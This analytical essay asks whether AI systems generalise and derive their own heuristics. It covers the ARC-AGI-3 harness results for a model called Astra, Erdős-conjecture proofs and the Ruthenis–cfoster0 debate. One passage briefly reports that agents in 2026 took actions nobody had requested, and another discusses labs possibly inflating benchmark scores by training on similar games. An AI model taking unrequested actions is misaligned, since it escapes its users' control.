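| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's weights were presumably the same in every run, and the standard harness already supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The adapter adds access to the model's earlier conclusions. This suggests that Astra adapts to a new game largely in context, by building on its own reasoning, and that its score falls when it has to reconstruct that reasoning from notes. Similarly, AdA adapted only when its network had access to stored experience.

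With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This odd result fits the explanation above, because a model that does not reason privately may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, where the harness preserves it.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Some press coverage misleadingly compared the higher figure with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, which came from the harder private games. Comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent is also misleading because the two models used different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s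 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

Part of Astra's lower score may reflect poor adaptation to an unfamiliar kind of memory rather than to unfamiliar games. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that removes it departs from the training conditions. An agent that generalised better would notice that its reasoning was disappearing and write fuller notes.

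Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction is reasonable because a general memory setting contains no knowledge of the games, whereas a purpose-built harness can include strategies that a person worked out. Opus 4.6 scored zero on another public game with or without the Duke software, which shows how narrow such help can be.

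### What Astra did in the games

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected agents to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The result rules out long trial and error within a game as the explanation for Astra's success. It does not show that Astra learns more cheaply than a person, since the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

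Astra's notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test, researchers let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that it built and corrected a model of an unfamiliar game. But route-finding programs are common in published code, so the method was probably familiar to Astra.

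Further results have appeared since October. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter, and that the team Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. These figures appeared on a small technology news site in December and need confirmation from ARC Prize. The competition score also measures something different, because entrants build their systems specifically for these games.

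### Practice on similar games

A laboratory could improve its score without seeing any of the private games by having a model generate thousands of similar games, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours the benchmark uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

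The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the model's large gain. The timing alone is weak evidence, because the foundation had released three preview games in July 2025 that developers of several earlier models could have imitated.

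Better evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have relied on existing expectations. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same genre. The model could also have learned about common game mechanics from ordinary text, and two games are too few to distinguish these explanations.

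Astra's score shows that it can handle private games in this format. How much of that ability would carry over to a different format is also unknown, and depends partly on what OpenAI trained it on. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations an agent meets in use.

### Problems that nobody had solved

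Unsolved mathematics problems rule out stored answers even when the questions are public. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on the website he runs, requiring that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

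An earlier episode shows why the choice of problems matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature that Bloom's website had not yet recorded.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this did not count because it cost $405.

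Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others only once in three attempts. The remaining failures therefore don't show that Astra can't solve those conjectures. Even five failed attempts at a conjecture would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned these solutions, because the latest published cutoff for their training data was June 2026. Models with later cutoffs may have seen them, so a fair comparison that includes those models can use only the other 51 conjectures.

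### Unknown answers and unfamiliar methods

An open problem has no known answer, but a familiar method may still solve it. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to such problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed.

For example, Astra proved the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. According to the conjecture, a graph with $n \geq k$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ edges contains every tree with $k$ points.

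The proof puts the points in a row and marks one that shares an edge with the point at the front. If the graph has $m$ edges, there are $2m(n-1)!$ ways to do this. An argument by induction then shows, for any tree $T$ with $k$ points, that

$$2m(n-1)! \le C(T) + (k-2)\,n!$$

where $C(T)$ counts the arrangements in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of $T$ that starts at the front. If the graph contains no copy of $T$, then $C(T)$ is zero, and dividing by $(n-1)!$ gives $m \le (k-2)n/2$. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

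Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are textbook techniques. The original step was choosing what to count, which nobody had managed in more than 60 years. The result is impressive, but it looks more like a new combination of known methods than a new method. The proof of another conjecture, about how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given pattern, is harder to classify. Bloom considers it the most difficult of the five and expects it will take some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

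OMEGA's transformative problems are the reverse of open conjectures, in that their answers are known but the method the model practised in training does not work. Astra's success on open conjectures therefore does not guarantee that it would abandon a well-practised method when it needed to.

### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded, thinks that high test scores are misleading. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example is a model that introduces a new bug while fixing another, then brings back the old bug when it fixes the new one.

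Sutskever suggests that developers choose training environments with the tests in mind, so that a new model will look good on release. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on the tests and disappoint in use. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agrees that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but more extreme.

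He also considers whether people learn quickly only because evolution prepared them. He says this might explain vision and movement, but probably not mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. A few days later he clarified that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

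Sutskever's claim is informed testimony rather than an experimental result, and he has a commercial interest in it because his company is pursuing a different approach. Astra's results since then count against the strongest reading of the claim, because in one family of unfamiliar games it needed fewer actions than the typical successful player. They don't test the rest of the claim, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience an agent gains within the game, while Sutskever's comparison includes all earlier practice. If Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, it would resemble his first student. A fair test would compare models with known amounts of relevant practice, both on benchmarks and in ordinary work, but the developers have not published the information this requires.

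### Reports from agents in use

Reports of what agents do outside benchmarks cover a wider range of situations but are harder to interpret. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model's training data could not have covered that challenge, but it may have included years of advice about the original Slay the Spire. A single win is also too little evidence to estimate how often the model would lose.

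In 2026 agents also took actions that nobody had requested. Such actions may still have been familiar from training, as circling in the lagoon was for the boat. A case report cannot establish whether the behaviour was new, because only the developer has the training records that could show this.

Case reports also lack a denominator, the total number of tasks the agents attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao making this complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same applies to strange behaviour. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something bizarre in one of every 100,000, there will be ten incidents a day. Earlier models may have behaved the same way at the same rate without anyone noticing. A developer could check by recreating the situation and running the current model and its predecessors in it many times.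 If only the current model behaved this way, the behaviour would be new relative to those predecessors, though the model might still have learned it in training.

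## Whether general intelligence needs to produce its own heuristics

A high score on an unfamiliar task does not show whether the system had to derive a new heuristic to get it, still less whether every generally intelligent system must be able to derive one. Ruthenis argues that every such system must. He developed the argument in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* (2022), which he labels highly speculative, and then in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. It runs roughly as follows:

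1. A generally intelligent agent has to act in domains it has never practised.
2. Stored heuristics cover only known kinds of problem.
3. The agent therefore needs a planner that can use any concept it forms, including one it formed a moment ago.
4. A system either has this ability or lacks it, just as a computing system either is or is not Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

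Step 3 is the claim that general intelligence needs to produce its own heuristics. Step 4 is the separate claim that this ability is all or nothing, and several of the objections below weaken step 4 without affecting step 3.

### From stored heuristics to a planner

Ruthenis justifies the first step by arguing that the world has many levels, each with its own rules. Nobody can predict a market by tracking particles, so an agent has to form the concept of a market and learn how markets behave. People also keep inventing new objects in mathematics and elsewhere, so no designer can list in advance all the concepts an agent will need.

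For the second step, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes an agent that plays platform games. If the height of its jump varies between levels, the agent can try one jump and adjust its other habits to suit. This adjustment is of a known kind, because height is a single number. But suppose the jump button also fires a projectile in some levels, and levels contain vases to protect, enemies to shoot and ceilings with spikes. The agent must then avoid jumping near vases or attacking from under spikes. It could store a rule for this combination, but 20 such features can combine in more than a million ways. Ruthenis concludes that the agent has to work out each adjustment from its goals. In his account, it does this first by experimenting, then by imagining a level and practising there, and eventually by planning.

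The example shows that an agent can't store a separate rule for every combination, but not that it needs new concepts. A fixed routine could list the predicted effects of pressing the button and refuse to press it if any is harmful. If the effects don't interact, 20 stored predictions would cover all million combinations. How much stored heuristics can cover therefore depends on how broadly one defines a "kind" of problem.

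The planner in step 3 works only if the agent can represent any environment and its planning can use whatever it represents. Representing any environment may need only a few starting concepts, which Ruthenis compares to NAND gates, simple electronic components from which engineers can build any logic circuit. Definitions built this way soon become too long to handle, so the agent also has to summarise, for instance by treating many traders as one market. If its heuristics apply only to individual traders, it won't know how to deal with a market until it has practised, even though it has the concept.

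### Learning a game from its rules

In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis imagines someone who has lost all memory of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). This person hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects them to win easily. They would first look over the rules and see, for example, that the centre is a good square to take, and then imagine some games.

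Counting shows why. The board has eight winning lines, of which four pass through the centre, three through each corner and two through the middle of each edge. If the first player chooses an opening square and both sides then move at random, the chances of winning come out in the same order:

| Opening square | Lines through it | First player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 69% |
| Corner | 3 | 61% |
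| Edge | 2 | 54% |

The count takes a few seconds and no practice. It is a very small case of heuristic generation, and it resembles problem relaxation because it leaves out the opponent's replies.

A heuristic derived from the rules can also be wrong. Suppose three in a row now loses at noughts and crosses. The centre is on more lines than any other square, so counting lines suggests avoiding it. But a first player who takes the centre can avoid losing by always playing directly opposite the opponent's last move. Opposite squares then always belong to different players, so the first player never completes a line through the centre. Any other line the first player could complete would mirror one the opponent had already completed, and the opponent would already have lost. Two people could therefore both derive heuristics from these rules, and one would play much better than the other.

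The person in the example has forgotten one game but still knows how to count, take turns and block an opponent. cfoster0, the main critic in the comments, makes the related point that animals lack the human representations needed to learn a game from a description. The example is good evidence that people can derive heuristics from rules, but much weaker evidence that they do it with a special algorithm rather than with ideas about games built up over a lifetime. This game also does not require the ability, because a machine could practise it thousands of times in an hour. Deriving heuristics matters more where mistakes have serious consequences or the agent gets only one attempt.

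### Training an agent to derive heuristics

Earlier in the debate, Ruthenis described the training that he thought would produce a heuristics generator. Developers would put the agent in scenarios for which it has no heuristics, either because they are new or because it met them too long ago to remember, and would somehow shape it to pass on the first try. The scenarios would vary widely. For example, a boat race might become a spaceship race or a contest to design the fastest boat. Some scenarios would give the agent just enough resources to win if it wasted none. The agent would also need to be curious enough to find strange solutions as it explored.

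Ruthenis added that the reward would have to distinguish useful creativity from random behaviour, and he thought it could do this only by measuring progress towards some consistent goal. He concluded that training good enough to produce general intelligence would also point the agent's heuristics generator at roughly that goal.

A commenter agreed that training has to improve the generator but thought that most of the improvement would come from a rich world with many possible sub-goals. An agent that wants to win a race may first have to find out what its controls do and then build a faster boat, and it can see from the results whether each attempt worked. Developers would need to make the agent generally goal-directed, and perhaps have it read books first, but they would not need to reward each part of heuristic generation separately.

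The commenter also argued that the generator doesn't have to be tied to the training goal. Once the agent knows that it needs a faster boat, thinking about the race only distracts it. A generator that accepts any sub-goal is more useful, and varied environments supply varied sub-goals.

Ruthenis agreed that the generator would be general-purpose, but argued that training would strengthen it only in episodes where the agent used it to earn reward. An agent that used it to steer more artistic circles would get no better at deriving heuristics. The commenter pointed out that this assumes the weights change only in response to reward at the end of an episode, and Ruthenis accepted that he had not considered other arrangements. The commenter's objection applies to current language-model agents, which learn a great deal by prediction before they receive any reward.

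Ruthenis's recipe also has a practical difficulty, since an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a scenario in which every attempt fails. Even a successful run would be hard to interpret, because an agent that passes a new scenario after a million varied ones may have a heuristics generator or just a very large stock of routines. The regression experiments partly support the idea that variety makes a network less likely to memorise, but those networks instead learned one fixed method, which failed when the tasks required squaring the inputs.

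### All or nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* acknowledges that Turing-completeness is easy to achieve. Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row using only that cell and its two neighbours, is Turing-complete. cfoster0 thinks this counts against the analogy, because general-purpose computers have been Turing-complete for decades and researchers have combined them with planning in many ways. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. AIXI seems to meet both of Ruthenis's requirements, but nobody could run it, and according to cfoster0 its practical approximations have not improved results nearly as much as other advances have. He infers that ability comes mainly from accumulating particular pieces of useful knowledge.

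Ruthenis answers that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite. A computer that has built a model of a new environment still needs a planner that can use the model. He also doubts that the planner could be both simple and useful by itself, since researchers would have found such a planner long ago and used it for everything. He expects it to be useful only when it has a complicated world model and many heuristics.

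This answer concedes a good deal, because if the planner is of little use without a large stock of knowledge, what a system can do also depends on that stock, which can grow gradually. Ruthenis says that the planner inherits its all-or-nothing character from Turing-completeness, but this does not follow. Two planners might both accept any new concept and still differ in how quickly they find a heuristic and how often it is right.

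Another commenter proposed a different analogy, the sum of a geometric series:

$$a + ar + ar^2 + \cdots = \frac{a}{1-r} \qquad (0 \le r < 1)$$

Suppose each new heuristic allows the system to derive $r$ further heuristics on average. Starting from $a$ heuristics, the system ends up with $2a$ if $r$ is 0.5 and $10a$ if $r$ is 0.9. At $r = 1$, the total grows without limit. This model has a sharp threshold at $r = 1$, so Ruthenis could be right that crossing it changes a great deal. But systems below the threshold would already derive some heuristics of their own, and observers would see the returns rise as $r$ approached 1.

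### Culture and other animals

Ruthenis cites human achievements as part of the evidence that a special ability exists. cfoster0 attributes these achievements to language and culture, which let people pool what they learned and pass on better concepts over many generations. On this view, people and other animals may learn and plan in much the same basic ways.

Ruthenis replies that culture depends on the general planner, because a concept learned from someone else is useless to a mind that can't plan with it. He points out that people with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before civilisation, and takes this to show that the ability needs time to produce visible results. The same delay would occur if knowledge had to accumulate first, so it does not favour either explanation. Another commenter objects to cfoster0 that if culture were enough, many more species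 should have it, and suggests that some initial mental ability started the process in humans.

Somebody may have derived a culturally transmitted heuristic by analysis, or many generations may have arrived at it by trial and error without anyone understanding why it worked. If most of what people know came from trial and error, a group could become very capable while its members derived few heuristics themselves.

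Ruthenis and cfoster0 disagree about animals in a similar way. Ruthenis's example is an animal that tastes a new fruit and, through a built-in reward, learns at the same moment what the fruit is and whether it is good. People, by contrast, can learn from a description alone. cfoster0 replies that animals also learn by watching others, build mental models and form new abstractions when a situation requires them.

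Ruthenis also argues indirectly that general intelligence exists. If nothing like it existed, he would expect some animals, perhaps octopuses, to succeed by methods that people could never understand, but people seem able to model any animal's thinking. cfoster0 answers that anything that works reliably has a mechanism, which people can discover with enough time and the right tools. There is also a selection problem, since people might not recognise a strategy if they could not understand it.

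Neither of them cites an animal experiment in this exchange. A suitable experiment would let an animal inspect a new mechanism without reward, then score only its first attempt to use the mechanism. If some animals passed, the all-or-nothing claim would be a much less appealing explanation of what makes people different. The result would not refute the necessity claim, because those animals could have both a weak general intelligence and a weak heuristics generator.

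### A large enough stock of heuristics

A stronger objection to the necessity claim comes from a concession in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. A model that has mastered a hundred board games may be able to play one more, and Ruthenis grants that, "in the limit", such generalisation leads to full general intelligence. The number of truly different kinds of problem may be limited, in which case a system with enough adjustable routines would never need to derive a new one.

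He answers that this route may require a prohibitive amount of resources. In the comments he compares it to a table listing the answer to every possible question, though he notes that language models are not quite like this. For strings of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need $10^{80}$ entries. The remaining claim is therefore about practicality rather than necessity in principle.

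The table exaggerates the cost, because routines can be combined. A system with 1,000 routines that can apply any three in sequence has a billion procedures available. What matters is how often a new problem calls for a routine the system does not have, and a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough way to measure this:

$$P(\text{next problem is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{problems seen so far}}$$

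If a company logs 10,000 tasks and 500 of them were each the only one of their kind, about 5 per cent of future tasks will be of a kind not yet in the log. A developer could track this figure as the log grows. Adding routines would be practical if the figure fell quickly towards zero, but if it levelled off before then, the agent would keep meeting problems that its routines did not cover. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are of the same kind, and a new problem may matter a great deal even if it is rare.

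### Explaining away success

Ruthenis also makes the nearby-games objection, which can be raised against almost any success by a language model. He accepts that inventing a new field of science on the spot would be definitive, but thinks only a strongly superintelligent system could do it. In 2023 he doubted that language models were generally intelligent, partly because they had produced no scientific breakthroughs. Astra's proofs of open conjectures in 2026 weaken that reason, though a sceptic can still describe them as new combinations of familiar techniques.

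A sceptic could say the same of the person who works out noughts and crosses, since that person has played many other games. When asked how he knows that people are generally intelligent, Ruthenis relies largely on introspection and on the fact that nobody has yet observed anything people can't model. He does not ask people to pass the test he sets for machines. To be fair to both people and machines, the critic has to state before the test which earlier problems would count as near.

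He suggests a better test in the comments. Researchers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics with few applications, train a model only on material from before a certain date, and then guide it step by step through the discoveries made since. Each step would be small, but together they would be too much for a single leap. The model could finish only by forming new concepts, keeping them and building on them, which step 3 requires of a general agent. The guide would have to avoid giving away the concepts, and choosing a suitable series of steps would be difficult. But a system of ordinary ability could pass this test, whereas it could not meet the demand for a new science.

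### What counts as general intelligence

Ruthenis describes general intelligence, among other ways, as a "heuristics generator" that quickly finds guidelines for acting well in a new environment. Under that description, general intelligence needs to produce its own heuristics by definition. The answer is different under other definitions.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure an agent by its performance across all computable environments:

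$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, which cannot exceed 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The score depends only on the agent's behaviour, so a table of stored responses scores the same as a planner that behaves identically. Because simple environments have most of the weight, a finite table could come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score if the set of possible observations is finite. The necessity claim is therefore false in principle under this definition. In practice, with ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 100 steps would need entries for $10^{100}$ histories, so any real agent with a high score would have to compute its responses. The formula does not determine whether that computation must include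 deriving heuristics.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge and its experience. A system gets little credit for a huge stock of routines, because it needed so much preparation to acquire them. The claim that general intelligence must produce its own heuristics is therefore nearly true for the highest-scoring systems, which must behave suitably on very unfamiliar tasks after very little experience. However, a system that learned every new game from three or four failed attempts would also score well, even if it never derived anything from the rules.

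Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, memory and on-the-spot reasoning. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, so a system with no on-the-spot reasoning could still score 90 per cent. Full marks appear to require something like heuristic generation, because on-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that learned habits and schemas can't solve alone. However, a model that had practised similar puzzles might pass the test with stored routines. This definition therefore leaves open whether general intelligence needs to produce its own heuristics, until someone can show that the test items are new enough to the system that stored routines can't solve them.

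### Inside the network or around it

The argument also depends on what counts as the system. One commenter pointed out that Ruthenis's description seems to cover gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, because it can learn new things across many kinds of problem. Ruthenis replied that we should judge the whole training loop, including its data and reward. He would call a loop generally intelligent if it could learn to handle any environment without help from another general intelligence. He thought no existing loop could, because when the environment changes, a person who already understands the new one has to adjust the reward.

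By this standard, people supply part of the generality of current systems. In AlphaEvolve, for example, they provide the evaluator and much of the problem's definition. Similarly, a laboratory can extend its model to more and more kinds of work by building a new environment whenever the model fails, although the network itself only receives routines. The staff notice what the model lacks and decide what practice would supply it. The laboratory and the network together could therefore be generally intelligent without a heuristics generator in the network.

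For an agent in use, the difference is mostly one of time. An agent whose rudder suddenly works in reverse needs a new rule before it reaches the rocks, and retraining would come too late. Developers could find out which part of the system produces new heuristics by changing a rule in a familiar task, then freezing the weights, disconnecting the evaluator and erasing the notes in turn. For Astra, the notes and private reasoning seem to matter a great deal. If a heuristic exists only in such a record and the record is lost, the agent has to derive it again the next time it needs it.
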